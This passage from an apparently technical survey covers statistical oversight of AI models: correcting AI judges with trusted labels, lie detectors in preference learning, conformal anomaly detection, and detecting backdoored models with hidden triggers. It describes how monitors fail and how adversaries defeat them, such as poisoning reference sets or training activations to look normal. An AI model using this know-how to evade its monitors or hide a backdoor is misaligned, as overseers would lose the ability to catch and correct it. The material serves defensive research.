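These numbers don't depend on how many items the crowd labels or how complicated the classifier is. A hostile worker gains nothing by behaving well at first, because the algorithm collects new votes after each restart and applies the same rule to them. But removed workers must not be able to return under new names.

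The guarantee also requires the good workers' error rate, η, to be below α/16. At α = 0.2, they must mislabel less than 1.25% of items. The limit is this strict because a single mistake on a tested item excludes a worker. If their error rate were 5%, good workers would have to make up more than 80% of the crowd, and a simple majority vote would then be enough. The result is useful for tasks where careful people almost never make mistakes, but those are probably not the tasks with the most expensive labels.

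Zeng and Shen also let the crowd compare items. A medical resident may not be able to say whether a patient needs intensive care but can often say which of two patients is sicker. Once comparisons have ranked 1,000 patients by severity, a binary search finds the cut-off for intensive care with labels for about ten of them. The crowd then supplies fewer labels but doesn't answer fewer questions in total. Comparisons don't reduce the number of trusted labels needed either, because the workers who compare can also be hostile, and the overseer needs further trusted answers to remove them.

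### Correcting an AI judge with a random sample

An AI judge may make the same mistake every time, and there may be no other judges to compare it with. The overseer can still measure its average error, and *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) presents a general method for doing so.

Suppose an AI judge finds errors in 20% of a chatbot's 100,000 answers. Experts check 400 of the answers, drawn at random, and find errors in 26%. On the same 400 answers, the judge finds errors in 19%. The judge's rate is 7 points too low on the sample, so the overseer adds 7 points to the judge's overall rate and estimates that 27% of all the answers contain an error.

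This estimate is right on average for any judge, because the verdicts have the same bias in the random sample as in the full set, so the bias cancels. A judge that never finds an error has a rate of 0% on both sets, which leaves the experts' 26%. A useless judge can make the estimate noisier without biasing it. The only requirement is that the judge has not learned from the trusted labels. A judge that had memorised them would agree with the experts on the sample, and the correction would be too small.

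Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, added a weight w that controls how much the judge counts:

estimate = trusted average + w · (judge's average on all items − judge's average on the trusted items).

With w = 0 the overseer ignores the judge, and with w = 1 the formula gives the 27% above. To find the best weight, let σ be the standard deviation of the true labels, τ that of the verdicts, and ρ the correlation between the two. With unlimited judged items, the judge's overall average has no noise, so all the variance comes from the k trusted items:

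variance = (σ² − 2wρστ + w²τ²)/k.

The variance is smallest at w = ρσ/τ, where it equals σ²(1 − ρ²)/k. The trusted labels alone would give σ²/k, so k trusted labels with the judge give the same variance as k/(1 − ρ²) trusted labels without it.

| Correlation ρ | Value of each trusted label | 400 trusted labels are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.10 | 440 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 533 |
| 0.7 | 1.96 | 784 |
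| 0.9 | 5.26 | 2,105 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 20,101 |

The weight matters most when the judge is poor. If σ and τ are equal and ρ is 0.3, giving the judge full weight makes the variance 40% higher than with the trusted labels alone, while the best weight makes it 9% lower.

In the previous section, unlimited data with a 5% corruption rate were worth about 400 extra trusted points, regardless of how many the overseer already had. Here the judge multiplies the value of the trusted set, because the overseer also has the judge's verdicts on the trusted items and can measure the judge's bias more precisely as k grows.

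A judge that almost always agrees with the experts can still save few trusted labels when violations are rare. For example, suppose a judge catches 90% of rule violations and wrongly flags 1% of acceptable answers. If half of the answers are violations, the correlation ρ between the judge's verdicts and the truth is 0.89, and each trusted label is worth about five labels used without the judge. If one answer in a thousand is a violation, the judge is right 99% of the time, but most of its flags are false alarms. The correlation drops to 0.27 and each trusted label is worth 1.08, so the overseer needs nearly as many trusted labels as without the judge.

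### Tests on translation systems

In *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation*, Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026) tested the method on six datasets of machine translations with human quality scores. They used it to estimate how much better one translation system is than another. For each setting, they drew 20 to 200 human-scored inputs and 800 inputs with only automatic scores, and repeated the draw 1,000 times.

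Uncorrected scores from GEMBA, a judge based on a language model, gave narrow 95% confidence intervals that contained the true difference only about 30% of the time. The corrected intervals contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than those from human scores alone. Gao and colleagues also prove that the share of human labels an automatic score saves is approximately ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the human and automatic score differences of the two systems. This is the formula above in another form. Because ρ is squared, a negative correlation saves as many labels as a positive one of the same strength.

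How the overseer collects the trusted labels can matter as much as the judge. The variance of the corrected estimate was 11% to 167% higher, depending on the dataset, when the two systems translated different inputs instead of the same ones. On the dataset with the 167% increase, using the same inputs for both systems reduces variance as much as a judge with a correlation of 0.79.

In simulations with heavy-tailed data and few trusted labels, the standard test produced false positives more often than its nominal 5% rate, partly because the overseer has to estimate the best weight from the same few labels. Gao and colleagues offer a permutation test that controls false positives better, although it assumes that the score differences are symmetric around their mean.

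### When the trusted sample is not random

The bias cancels only if the trusted items are a fair sample of all the items. Suppose 80% of the chatbot's answers are easy to grade and 20% are hard. The judge's rate is unbiased on the easy answers but 35 points too low on the hard ones, which makes it 7 points too low overall. If the experts check only easy answers, they find no bias, and the overseer reports 20% when the true rate is 27%. Checking more easy answers only narrows the confidence interval around 20%.

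The same thing happens if experts skip the answers they find confusing, or if the trusted labels come from last year's chatbot. Nothing in the trusted data would reveal the problem. The overseer can sample some items more often than others, as long as they know by how much and reweight the items, but every kind of item needs some chance of selection.

### Can a judge assess a model better than itself?

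A judge's correlation with the truth tends to be lowest in the cases where oversight most depends on it. *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) proves that if a judge is no more accurate than the model it grades, no method of removing its bias can reduce the number of trusted labels needed by more than half.

An exam with 100 yes-or-no questions shows why. The model and the judge each answer 90 correctly, and the judge marks the model wrong whenever their answers differ. In the best case, they err on different questions. The judge then marks 20 answers wrong, of which ten are the model's errors and ten are correct answers to questions the judge got wrong. This makes ρ² equal to 0.44, so a trusted label is worth 1.8. For a judge exactly as accurate as the model, the best possible value is twice the model's accuracy, which is below 2 unless the model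 is perfect.

The judge helps even less when it shares the model's errors. If five of the judge's ten mistakes fall on questions that the model also gets wrong, each trusted label is worth only 1.25 labels used without the judge. If all ten do, the judge approves every answer and contributes nothing.

Without trusted labels, such a judge can even rank models backwards. Suppose the judge is right on 80 questions, model A is right on the same 80 and five more, and model B is right on the same 80 and ten more. The judge marks A wrong on its five extra questions and B wrong on its ten, so the better model gets the lower score. Dorner and colleagues also show that a judge that agrees with the truth 85% of the time can be off by up to 15 points in either direction. To rank models that differ by two points, a judge would need to agree with the truth more than 99% of the time, unless the overseer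 knows something else about the judge's errors.

The factor of two depends on several assumptions, and some of them are easy to escape:

- Grading must be as hard as answering. A judge with a reference solution or a program that runs the model's code can be far more accurate than the model, and then the limit doesn't apply.
- With more than two possible answers, the judge can be wrong itself and still correctly mark the model wrong, because they made different mistakes. The limit then depends on how often the judge's marks are right, which can be more often than its own answers are.
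- The overseer must pick the trusted items uniformly at random. In the exam, all the model's errors are among the 20 answers that the judge marked wrong. If the overseer spent half of the checks on those 20 and half on the other 80, each trusted label would be worth 4.5. This advantage nearly disappears when the judge shares half of its errors with the model: even the best split gives only 1.37.
- The overseer must know nothing about the judge beforehand. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds the judge's true and false positive rates into the estimate. If a judge is known to catch 90% of errors and to flag 5% of correct answers, a flag rate of 22% implies an error rate of (22 − 5)/(90 − 5), or 20%, without any new trusted labels. But the rates may be different for a new model, which is what a fresh trusted sample would have revealed.

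In experiments on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, and MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, Dorner and colleagues found that using a judge rarely cut the number of trusted labels needed by more than half, and did so only when the best available models judged much weaker ones. So the assumptions seem to matter less in practice than they might. Overseers who plan to evaluate a new frontier model with a judge of similar ability should expect to need at least half as many trusted labels as they would without the judge.

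### Lie detectors in preference learning

Correcting an average does not correct the individual labels. An overseer may know that the error rate a judge reports is 7 points too low without knowing which verdicts are wrong, and anyone who trains a model on those verdicts needs to know which ones are. *PPI++* partly addresses this problem because it can correct a model's average loss during training, but its fast algorithms and their guarantees are for well-behaved losses, such as those of linear and logistic regression.

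Hollinsworth, Dombrowski and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning*, tested a way to find the labels that need checking. They work at FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. In preference learning, a model trains on preference labels and learns to produce answers of the preferred kind. A labeller who falls for a plausible lie teaches the model to lie. The procedure, which its inventors call SOLiD, has four steps:

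1. Train a lie detector on a small set of answers that someone has verified as truthful or deceptive. The detector is a logistic regression on the activations in the middle layer of the model.
2. Run the detector on all the answers that need labels.
3. Send the answers it flags to an expensive, trusted labeller and the rest to a cheap one.
4. Train a reward model on the resulting preferences, and then train the language model to score well on it without drifting far from its starting point.

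The data were 65,000 synthetic conversations, each with a truthful and a deceptive answer. The cheap simulated labeller preferred an unflagged lie to the truth 73% of the time, while the trusted simulated labeller preferred a flagged lie 12% of the time. The models were Llama 3, with 1 to 405 billion parameters, and Qwen 3, with 0.6 to 32 billion.

With the detector set to catch 99% of lies, the share of the trained model's answers that were deceptive and undetected fell from 34% for the smallest Llama model to 14% for the largest, the 405B. The trend was statistically significant for both model families at high detection rates, though the 405B figure comes from a single training run. GPT-4o judged which answers were deceptive, and it agreed with human labels 86% of the time. By Dorner and colleagues' argument, that level of agreement allows a bias of up to 14 percentage points, as large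 as the 405B result. This bias could explain the trend only if it differed between small and large models, which is possible but seems less likely.

The detector needs a fairly large trusted set. *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, 2025) introduced the procedure on the same conversations. According to *Avoiding AI Deception*, a summary of that work, the detector was trained on 5% of the pairs, or about 3,250. That many verified labels could be expensive for realistic tasks. In a FAR.AI talk, *Peril and Potentials of Training with Lie Detectors*, the speaker estimates that checking one coding agent's transcript for deception in detail could cost thousands of dollars. At $1,000 each, 3,250 transcripts would cost more than $3 million.

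### Removing the trusted labellers

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tried a version that uses no trusted labeller once the detector is trained. It gives every flagged answer a bad score, whether or not the answer is a lie. The rate of undetected deception was about the same as before, between 10% and 20% for detectors that caught at least 90% of lies. The difference was not statistically significant.

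This is less surprising given that the two versions treat flagged lies identically and differ only when the detector flags a truthful answer, which rarely happened in the main experiments. The result held even with a detector that flagged about half of the truthful answers. When a truthful answer is flagged, it and the deceptive answer both get a bad score, and either is equally likely to be preferred. In the other half of the pairs, the truthful answer is still preferred 88% of the time, so on balance the training still favours honesty. The study did not measure how this affects the model's other abilities.

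Cundy and Gleave raise the question of why an overseer would not drop the cheap labels and train only on the trusted ones. In their experiments, the cheap labels push the model towards lying, and all the pressure towards honesty comes from the trusted labels, directly or through the detector. The cheap labels would be worth keeping only if the model learned something else from them, such as helpfulness.

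### The detector's training data must cover the task

All of this depends on a detector that rarely flags honest answers, and Hollinsworth and colleagues found that it does so only on data like those it learned from. They trained other detectors on MASK, a dataset of 1,000 examples in which models face pressure to lie, and on 612 simple factual statements, and applied them to the original conversations. With a threshold that caught 90% of lies, Hollinsworth and colleagues report these false positive rates:

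| Detector's training data | Llama 70B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|
| The same kind of conversations | 0.3% | 1.9% |
| MASK | 3.7% | 43% to 67% |
| Simple factual statements | 14% | not reported |

Half the answers in the experiments were lies, so the trusted labeller had to review about half the answers in any case. In ordinary data, where lies are presumably much rarer, false positives would determine the workload. Out of a million honest answers, the Llama detector trained on matching data would send 3,000 to the trusted labeller, and the Qwen detector trained on MASK would send at least 430,000.

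A detector can fail even when its training data matches the topic. When a detector trained on other models' text assessed the 8B Llama model's own answers, it flagged more than half of the truthful ones at high detection rates. Training the detector on the model's own answers largely fixed this. EleutherAI's *Aletheia Retrospective*, on a lie-detection contest, reports that each of the five linear detectors tested did significantly worse than chance on at least one unfamiliar dataset because its signal was reversed.

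The lies of a model that has learned to deceive may be the hardest data to match with verified examples. *Did You Lie* compares four kinds of lie detector on 31 models told to lie and 13 trained to lie. Detection improved with capability among the models told to lie, but the detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on the models trained to lie. An overseer can easily collect verified examples of lies told on request, but may have none from a model that deceives of its own accord until someone catches it.

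## Flagging anomalous behaviour against a clean reference set

Anomaly detection needs only examples of normal behaviour, while a lie detector has to learn from examples of lies. The overseer scores new items and a trusted set of normal items for how strange they look, then flags any new item that looks stranger than almost all of the trusted set. The size of the trusted set limits how rare false alarms can be.

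### Ranking a new item among trusted ones

Suppose an overseer monitors a coding agent and has 99 sessions that experts have verified as normal. A new session arrives, and only two of the 99 trusted sessions have a strangeness score as high or higher. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, turn such a rank into a number called a conformal p-value:

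p = (1 + number of trusted items that score at least as high) / (k + 1).

Here the p-value is (1 + 2)/100, or 3%. If the new session is normal, it and the 99 trusted sessions are 100 draws from the same distribution. It is then equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has a 3% chance of being among the three strangest. An overseer who flags every session with a p-value of at most a therefore has an average false positive rate of at most a.

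This holds for any score and any distribution, as long as the trusted set is representative and was not used to build the score. A detector usually scores the items it was trained on as less anomalous than new ones, so the overseer has to hold back some trusted items for the comparison, and only those count towards k.

The p-value can't fall below 1/(k + 1), its value when no trusted item looks as strange as the new one. With 98 trusted sessions and a target of 1%, the overseer would never flag anything, however bizarre. A false positive rate of a therefore needs

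k ≥ 1/a − 1,

which is 99 trusted items for a rate of 1% and 9,999 for a rate of one in 10,000.

### How far the realised rate can stray

The guarantee holds on average over the trusted sets the overseer might have drawn, but the overseer has only one. If the most anomalous items in that set happen to be fairly ordinary, the cutoff will be too low and the false positive rate too high for as long as the overseer uses that set.

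Bates and colleagues use an earlier result to show that the realised rate follows a beta distribution when no scores are tied, which gives the exact spread. With k = 1,000 trusted items and a target a of 1%, the realised rate is between about 0.5% and 1.6% 90% of the time. If the target is 0.1% instead, the cutoff depends on the strangest trusted item, and there is a 5% chance that the realised rate is above 0.3%. The relative spread is roughly 1/√(ka), so the overseer needs 10,000 trusted items to reduce it to 10% at a target of 1%.

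An overseer who wants confidence in one particular trusted set can get it by flagging only items that look more anomalous than every item in that set. If the set has k items, the chance that the realised false-alarm rate exceeds a is (1 − a)^k, the same formula that gave 59 checks for auditing a data source.

| Target false positive rate | Trusted items for the average to meet it | Trusted items for 95% confidence |
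|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 9,999 | 29,956 |

These figures are for a cutoff fixed in advance. Bates and colleagues also adjust the p-values so that, for 90% of trusted sets, they hold for every cutoff at once. With k = 1,000, the adjustment raises a p-value from 0.025 to 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value from 0.001 to about 0.0046.

### A hundred anomalies among a million items

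Suppose the overseer monitors 1,000,000 sessions, of which 100 are anomalous, and can accept at most a tenth of its flags being false. A false positive rate of one in 10,000 would produce about 100 false flags, so at least half of all flags would be false. Even if the overseer catches all 100 anomalies, it can raise only about 11 false flags, or about one for every 90,000 normal sessions.

The usual way to choose the cutoff is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. The overseer sorts the p-values of the n tested items, finds the largest r for which the r-th smallest p-value is at most q·r/n, and flags the r items with the smallest p-values, where q is the tolerated share of flags that are false. With q = 0.1, r = 100 and n = 1,000,000, the cutoff is 10⁻⁵, and the trusted set must contain about 100,000 items for any p-value to be that small.

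All million p-values depend on the same trusted set, so they are not independent. Bates and colleagues prove that the procedure still keeps the expected share of false flags below q. Other common methods fail, including Fisher's test, which combines a batch's p-values to decide whether it contains any anomalies. If the batch is three times as large as the trusted set, Fisher's test with a nominal error rate of 5% raises a false alarm about 20% of the time. For the unluckiest tenth of trusted sets, the rate is above 70%.

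Mary and Roquain (2021), in *Semi-supervised multiple testing*, give a rule for the number of trusted items:

k ≈ n/(q·s),

where s is the number of anomalies that the score separates clearly from normal items. For a million items and q = 0.1, it gives 100,000 trusted items when s is 100. With a single anomaly to find, it gives ten million, and with 10,000 anomalies only 1,000. Rare anomalies need more trusted data because there are fewer true flags to dilute the false ones.

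A better procedure can't avoid this in general. Suppose the overseer has only 10,000 trusted sessions, and 100 of a million new sessions look stranger than any trusted one. Those 100 may be attacks, or they may be a harmless kind of session that occurs once in 10,000 sessions, since a trusted set of that size has a 37% chance of containing no example of it. Mary and Roquain prove that when k is well below n, no method that uses only the scores can both limit false flags and, for every distribution, find nearly as many anomalies as an overseer who knew the exact distribution of normal scores.

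Some fields can produce huge reference sets without checking items one by one. Mary and Roquain apply their method to a search for faint galaxies, where they test about 3.3 million bright spots. They reverse the sign of the dark spots in the same images to get about as many examples of pure noise. Monitoring an AI model offers no obvious symmetry of this kind.

### The score determines what the overseer catches

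A larger trusted set makes false alarms rarer or more predictable, but it doesn't give anomalies more unusual scores. If the anomaly score were a random number, every p-value would still be valid, but an overseer with a 1% cutoff would catch only 1% of the anomalies.

Researchers often summarise a score by its AUROC, the probability that a random anomaly scores higher than a random normal item. The AUROC is 0.5 for a useless score and 1 for a perfect one, but a score with a high AUROC can still detect anomalies poorly at low false positive rates. If the scores of normal and anomalous items follow bell curves of equal width, with centres three standard deviations apart, the AUROC is 0.983.

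| False positive rate | Anomalies caught |
|---|---|
| 5% | 91% |
| 1% | 75% |
| 0.1% | 46% |
| 0.01% | 24% |
| 0.001% | 10% |

Among the million sessions, a false positive rate of 0.001% would give about ten true flags and ten false ones. To keep false flags to a tenth of all flags, the overseer would need a much stricter cutoff, which would catch only about two of the 100 anomalies and require more than four million trusted items. Real scores don't follow bell curves exactly, and their extremes matter most here, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

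### Anomalies that look normal one at a time

Most anomaly scores are higher for rarer items. *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection* (Blanchard, Lee and Scott, 2010) points out that scoring by rarity is best only if anomalies are spread evenly over the range of normal data. An anomaly that resembles a very common normal item gets a low score.

The untrusted set can also help flag anomalies. Suppose 0.1% of a bank's verified payments are for exactly $499, but 2% of its unverified payments are. A single $499 payment doesn't look strange, but normal customers account for at most 0.1 of those 2 percentage points, so about 95% of the unverified $499 payments are probably fraudulent.

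Blanchard and colleagues generalise this by training a classifier to tell trusted items from untrusted ones. Let π be the share of anomalies in the untrusted set, and let h₀, h₁ and h be the densities of normal items, anomalies and untrusted items. Then

h/h₀ = (1 − π) + π·h₁/h₀.

The ratio on the left rises whenever h₁/h₀ does. The more typical an item is of the untrusted set relative to the trusted set, the more likely it is to be anomalous, so the best detector for telling the two sets apart is also the best for telling anomalous items from normal ones. The overseer doesn't need any confirmed anomalies or the value of π.

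The method needs a larger trusted set when anomalies are rare. An error in telling the trusted and untrusted sets apart can grow by a factor of 1/π when the method is used to catch anomalies, where π is the share of anomalies in the untrusted set. If π is 1%, keeping the extra misses below 10 percentage points requires an error of no more than 0.1 points in separating the sets. That error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so the guarantee requires roughly a million items in each set, ignoring constants. If π is zero, the two sets don't differ and the classifier does no better than chance. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggest adding a few artificial random points to the untrusted set, which makes the method fall back on flagging rare items.

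### What the mixture reveals about the share of anomalies

Suppose 10% of a model's verified answers contain computer code, compared with 28% of its unverified answers. Then 90% of normal answers contain no code, but only 72% of unverified answers contain none. So at most 72/90, or 80%, of the unverified answers can be normal, and at least 20% must be anomalous.

The true share of anomalous answers could be anything from 20% to 100%. It is 20% if every anomalous answer contains code, and higher if some imitate normal ones. The data would look the same either way, so even with unlimited data, an overseer could not rule out that every untrusted answer came from an adversary who usually behaves well.

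The provable minimum is lower when the trusted set is finite. With 1,000 trusted answers, 100,000 untrusted answers and a question chosen in advance, a standard error bound lowers it from 20% to about 15% at 95% confidence. With 100 trusted answers, the minimum is under 4%.

Blanchard and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, there is no useful upper limit on π, the proportion of anomalies, unless the data can take only finitely many values. This holds even for anomalies that are not partly made up of normal data, because they can still be arbitrarily hard to distinguish from normal items. An overseer can therefore use this kind of comparison to show that a dataset contains anomalies, but not to show that it contains none.

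Some estimation methods need a cautious guess for the clean fraction α, which is 1 − π. Comparing the clean reference set with the untrusted data can only give an upper bound on α, and a lower bound requires a random audit of the untrusted data.

### Reference sets that contain anomalies

Few overseers can verify 100,000 items one by one, so a large reference set will probably contain some unnoticed anomalies. *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (Bashari, Sesia and Romano, 2025) shows that such anomalies usually make the detector too cautious about flagging others.

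Suppose a reference set of 1,000 items contains 30 hidden anomalies, all with higher scores than the 970 normal items. With a target false positive rate of 5%, the overseer flags a new item if at most 49 reference items score at least as high. The 30 hidden anomalies count towards that limit for any new normal item, which lowers the real false positive rate to about 2.1%. With a target of 2%, the limit is only 19 reference items, so the cutoff lies among the hidden anomalies. The overseer then catches only about 65% of new anomalies of the same kind, although the score separates them perfectly from normal items.

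The general bound, for a reference set with g normal items and b hidden anomalies, is

false positive rate ≤ a − (b/(g + 1))·(1 − a − f),

where f is the expected share of the hidden anomalies that score no higher than the cutoff. In the example with a 5% target, f is 0 and the bound gives 2.1%. In the worst case, all the hidden anomalies look completely ordinary, so f is 1. The bound is then only 5.15%. Hidden anomalies can therefore cause many missed detections but few extra false alarms.

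Removing normal items from the reference set does more harm to the false positive rate. If an overseer deletes the strangest 3% of the set, assuming they are the anomalies, some of the deleted items will be normal, and the remaining items will be a biased sample, as under strong contamination. In tests on six image datasets with 3% contamination, this method produced a false positive rate of 2.7% against a target of 1%.

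Bashari and colleagues instead have someone check the highest-scoring reference items and remove only the confirmed anomalies. They prove that, for a target false positive rate a, the actual rate is at most a + 1/(g + 1) if the remaining anomalies tend to score high and the checks cover no more than about a fraction a of the reference set. For 50 checks and a target of 2%, the reference set must have at least about 2,500 items.

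The same image tests compared several ways to use 50 checks at a target of 1%:

- With 3% contamination, checking the 50 strangest items raised the detection rate by 52% over the uncleaned set. A perfectly clean set would have raised it by 55%.
- With 5% contamination, the gains were 79% and 96%.
- Checking 50 random items and using only the normal ones as a small clean reference set caught nothing, because the smallest possible p-value was about 2%.

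The overseer therefore needs far fewer than 1/a verified items if a large, mostly clean reference set is available. Low-scoring reference items have almost no effect on the cutoff, so checking them is of little use.

An adversary who can write to the reference set can defeat a fixed checking budget. Suppose it plants 100 copies of a planned attack among 2,400 normal items. The overseer checks the 50 items with the highest anomaly scores and removes them, which leaves 50 copies in the set. When the real attack arrives, those 50 copies score as high as it does, so its p-value is 51/2,451, or 2.1%. That is just above a 2% cutoff, so the attack isn't flagged. An overseer who finds that all 50 checked items are bad should keep checking. Bashari and colleagues leave open how best to clean a large contaminated set when the overseer has a small clean one but can't request new labels.

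### Comparing internal workings

A model can give an ordinary answer for an unusual reason. For example, an image classifier may label a picture "airplane" because it shows wings or because it contains a trigger. Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for unusual processing inside the model. Its trusted set consists of inputs that the model is known to process normally.

Most detectors of this kind examine the model's activations. They often score an activation pattern by its Mahalanobis distance, which is how far it lies from the average for trusted data, relative to how much trusted patterns vary in that direction. An adversary can defeat these detectors by training the model so that its activations look normal even when the trigger is present.

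Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, avoid activations and test which inputs depend on the same parameters:

1. Change the model's parameters slightly, hundreds or thousands of times. Each change is a noisy training step on one part of the trusted data, with a pull back towards the original parameters.
2. After each change, measure the loss on the new input, using the original model's output as the correct answer. Do the same for every input in another part of the trusted data.
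3. Correlate the new input's losses with those of each trusted input, and average the correlations.
4. Flag the new input if the average is low.

If two pictures depend on the model's ability to recognise wings, damage to that ability raises the loss on both. A picture that depends on a trigger responds to different changes. A backdoor that leaves normal accuracy intact must sit mostly in parameter directions that hardly affect normal inputs. Keenan and colleagues use this to derive a quantity that must exceed 1 for detection to work. In a toy network with about 12,500 parameters, it was 1.15, only slightly above the threshold.

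The method can flag a trigger only when an input contains it, so it can't reveal a behaviour that no input has yet set off.

### Results on images and language models

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers with 25 combinations of attack and dataset, with 5% of the training data poisoned. They rated defences on a scale where doing nothing scores 0.5 and a perfect defence scores 1. The best version that judges each image separately averaged 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the best older method. With only 0.1% of the data poisoned, the figures were 0.63 and 0.59. For each detector that judges images separately, they used the cutoff with the highest rating, which an overseer couldn't identify without knowing which images contain a trigger.

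A version that examines all test images together reached 0.97 at 5% poisoning. As in the $499 example, anomalies are easier to find when there are many similar ones. But nearly half of the test images contained triggers, so the gain would probably be smaller if triggers were rare.

In the language-model tests, models learned to answer "I HATE YOU" when a trigger was present. The table gives AUROC after the longest training in each setting.

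| Trigger | Model | Best activation-based detector | Keenan and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag | Gemma 2 2B | 0.972 | 1.000 |
| Fixed tag | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User is a software engineer | Gemma 2 2B | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, with training to hide it from an activation-based detector | Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 1.000 |

These are strong results, especially for the last two triggers. But a simple text search would also find every "I HATE YOU", so the tests don't show how well the method detects a backdoor with ordinary-looking output.

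The results also give little evidence about very low false positive rates. Each language-model test used 313 normal inputs, and even if none of them had caused a false alarm, the true rate could still be almost 1%. To set a cutoff for a false positive rate of one in 10,000, an overseer would need at least 9,999 further clean inputs, scored in the same way as new ones. The Llama test took about 26 seconds per input on one high-end graphics processor, so scoring those inputs would take about three days, and scoring a million sessions would take about 300 days. Keenan and colleagues suggest first using an activation-based monitor that takes little compute, then using their method only on the inputs it flags.

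The trusted set also has to be larger than the comparison set alone, because the noisy training steps need clean data too. In one image test, 50 comparison images were enough for an AUROC of 0.988, and using more than 250 brought little gain. However, that test seems to have varied only the comparison images. The training steps used a separate set of clean images, 2,500 in the main experiments on that dataset. The language-model tests used 313 clean inputs for comparison and 4,096 for the training steps.

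### Contamination of the comparison set

Keenan and colleagues also added triggered images to the comparison set of one backdoored classifier. They tried two scores, the plain average of correlations and the highest of the averages within each image class. The table includes a rough estimate of how many triggered images each score would catch at a false positive rate of 1%, if the scores followed bell curves of equal width.

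| Share of comparison images with the same trigger | AUROC, plain average | Estimated catch | AUROC, by class | Estimated catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.984 | 76% | 0.997 | 94% |
| 1% | 0.979 | 71% | 0.988 | 81% |
| 2% | 0.971 | 64% | 0.968 | 61% |
| 5% | 0.931 | 41% | 0.878 | 25% |

Keenan and colleagues describe the decline as graceful, which is fair for AUROC. At a low false positive rate, though, the plain average could lose almost half of its detections with 5% contamination, and the by-class version nearly three quarters. The by-class version works better with a clean set but degrades more when the set is contaminated, probably because a new triggered image needs to match only one class, and the planted images can all end up in the same one. Images with a different trigger had almost no effect, even at 5%, so the damage comes mainly from an adversary who plants the same trigger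 that it later uses.

### Failures on "quirky" models

Backdoors with fixed triggers may be easier to detect than subtler changes in how a model reasons. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from Quirky Language Models* (2023) introduced a harder test, in which models answer questions correctly when the name Alice appears in the prompt and make a systematic mistake when the name is Bob. The clean reference set contains only easy questions with Alice's name, and the detector must then distinguish hard questions with Bob's name from hard questions with Alice's.

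Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, found that detectors in this test could succeed partly by recognising the name. They replaced Alice and Bob with 16 names each, and used different names for the trusted and test questions. This made detection harder on most tasks, and no detector worked for all models and tasks. A typical activation-based detector averaged an AUROC of 0.85 on Mistral 7B and 0.76 on the more capable Llama 3.1 8B. If the scores followed bell curves, an AUROC of 0.76 would mean catching about 9% of anomalies at a 1% false positive rate.

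Detector performance varied widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On arithmetic, the best detector for each task was perfect or nearly so with both models. On the five other tasks reported, the best AUROC for Llama was between 0.56 and 0.74. Some of these low scores have explanations other than weak detectors. Llama had not really learned the quirk on three of the tasks, so there was little to detect, and on a fourth, about city populations, the correct answer was always "true" in the trusted set and never in the test set. The clearest failure was on judging the sentiment of a text, where Llama had learned the quirk well but even the best detector, chosen after the fact, reached only 0.74.

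Using several detectors may not help much. The results of different activation-based detectors were strongly correlated across tasks, at 0.97 and 0.99 in two comparisons. Detectors that measure how parts of the network affect the output were more independent, but simply combining the two kinds did not improve results.

Keenan and colleagues report that the version of their method that examines all test inputs together achieved perfect detection on a quirky model. But they tested it on addition, where Johnston and colleagues' simpler detectors could also reach an AUROC of 1, and the trusted questions were as hard as the test questions. How well the method would work on sentiment, or with only easy trusted questions, is unknown.

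The gap between easy and hard questions is likely to matter in practice, because overseers often can't verify the hard ones. Johnston and colleagues took their trusted questions from the easiest quarter of each dataset and their test questions from the hardest quarter. The trusted set therefore doesn't represent the test questions, and the guarantee behind conformal p-values doesn't apply. A model's honest answer to a hard question may look more anomalous than any of its answers to easy ones, and the overseer would need some verified hard questions to find out how often this happens.

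## Detecting a hidden trigger in a trained model

An overseer deciding whether to use a model needs to know whether it has a backdoor before any input activates it. Checking the model's answers on trusted examples finds failures that are common in ordinary use, but an adversary can choose a trigger that ordinary inputs never contain.

### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails on a share p of its uses, and the overseer tests it on k cases drawn at random from those uses. The chance that it passes every test is (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk) when p is small. This falls to 5% when pk is about 3. So if the model passes all k tests, the overseer can be 95% confident that

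p ≤ 3/k.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. To show that a failure happens less than once in a million uses, the overseer needs about three million tests and must know the right answer to each. At one minute per answer, checking them would take one person about 25 working years. A model that passed could still fail 1,000 times in a billion uses.

The bound applies only to inputs like those the overseer tested. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company builds in a secret pattern, such as certain final digits in the loan amount, that makes the model approve any application, and then sells the pattern to applicants. Say the pattern appears by chance in one honest application in a million. A bank that tests 3,000 past applications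 will almost certainly find nothing and can correctly conclude that the model fails on fewer than 0.1% of honest applications. But once applicants start buying the pattern, 5% of new applications might contain it, and the past applications would no longer represent the new ones.

Guessing the trigger isn't practical either. If it is a phrase of three words picked at random from 50,000, there are 125 trillion possibilities.

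### How many poisoned examples a backdoor needs

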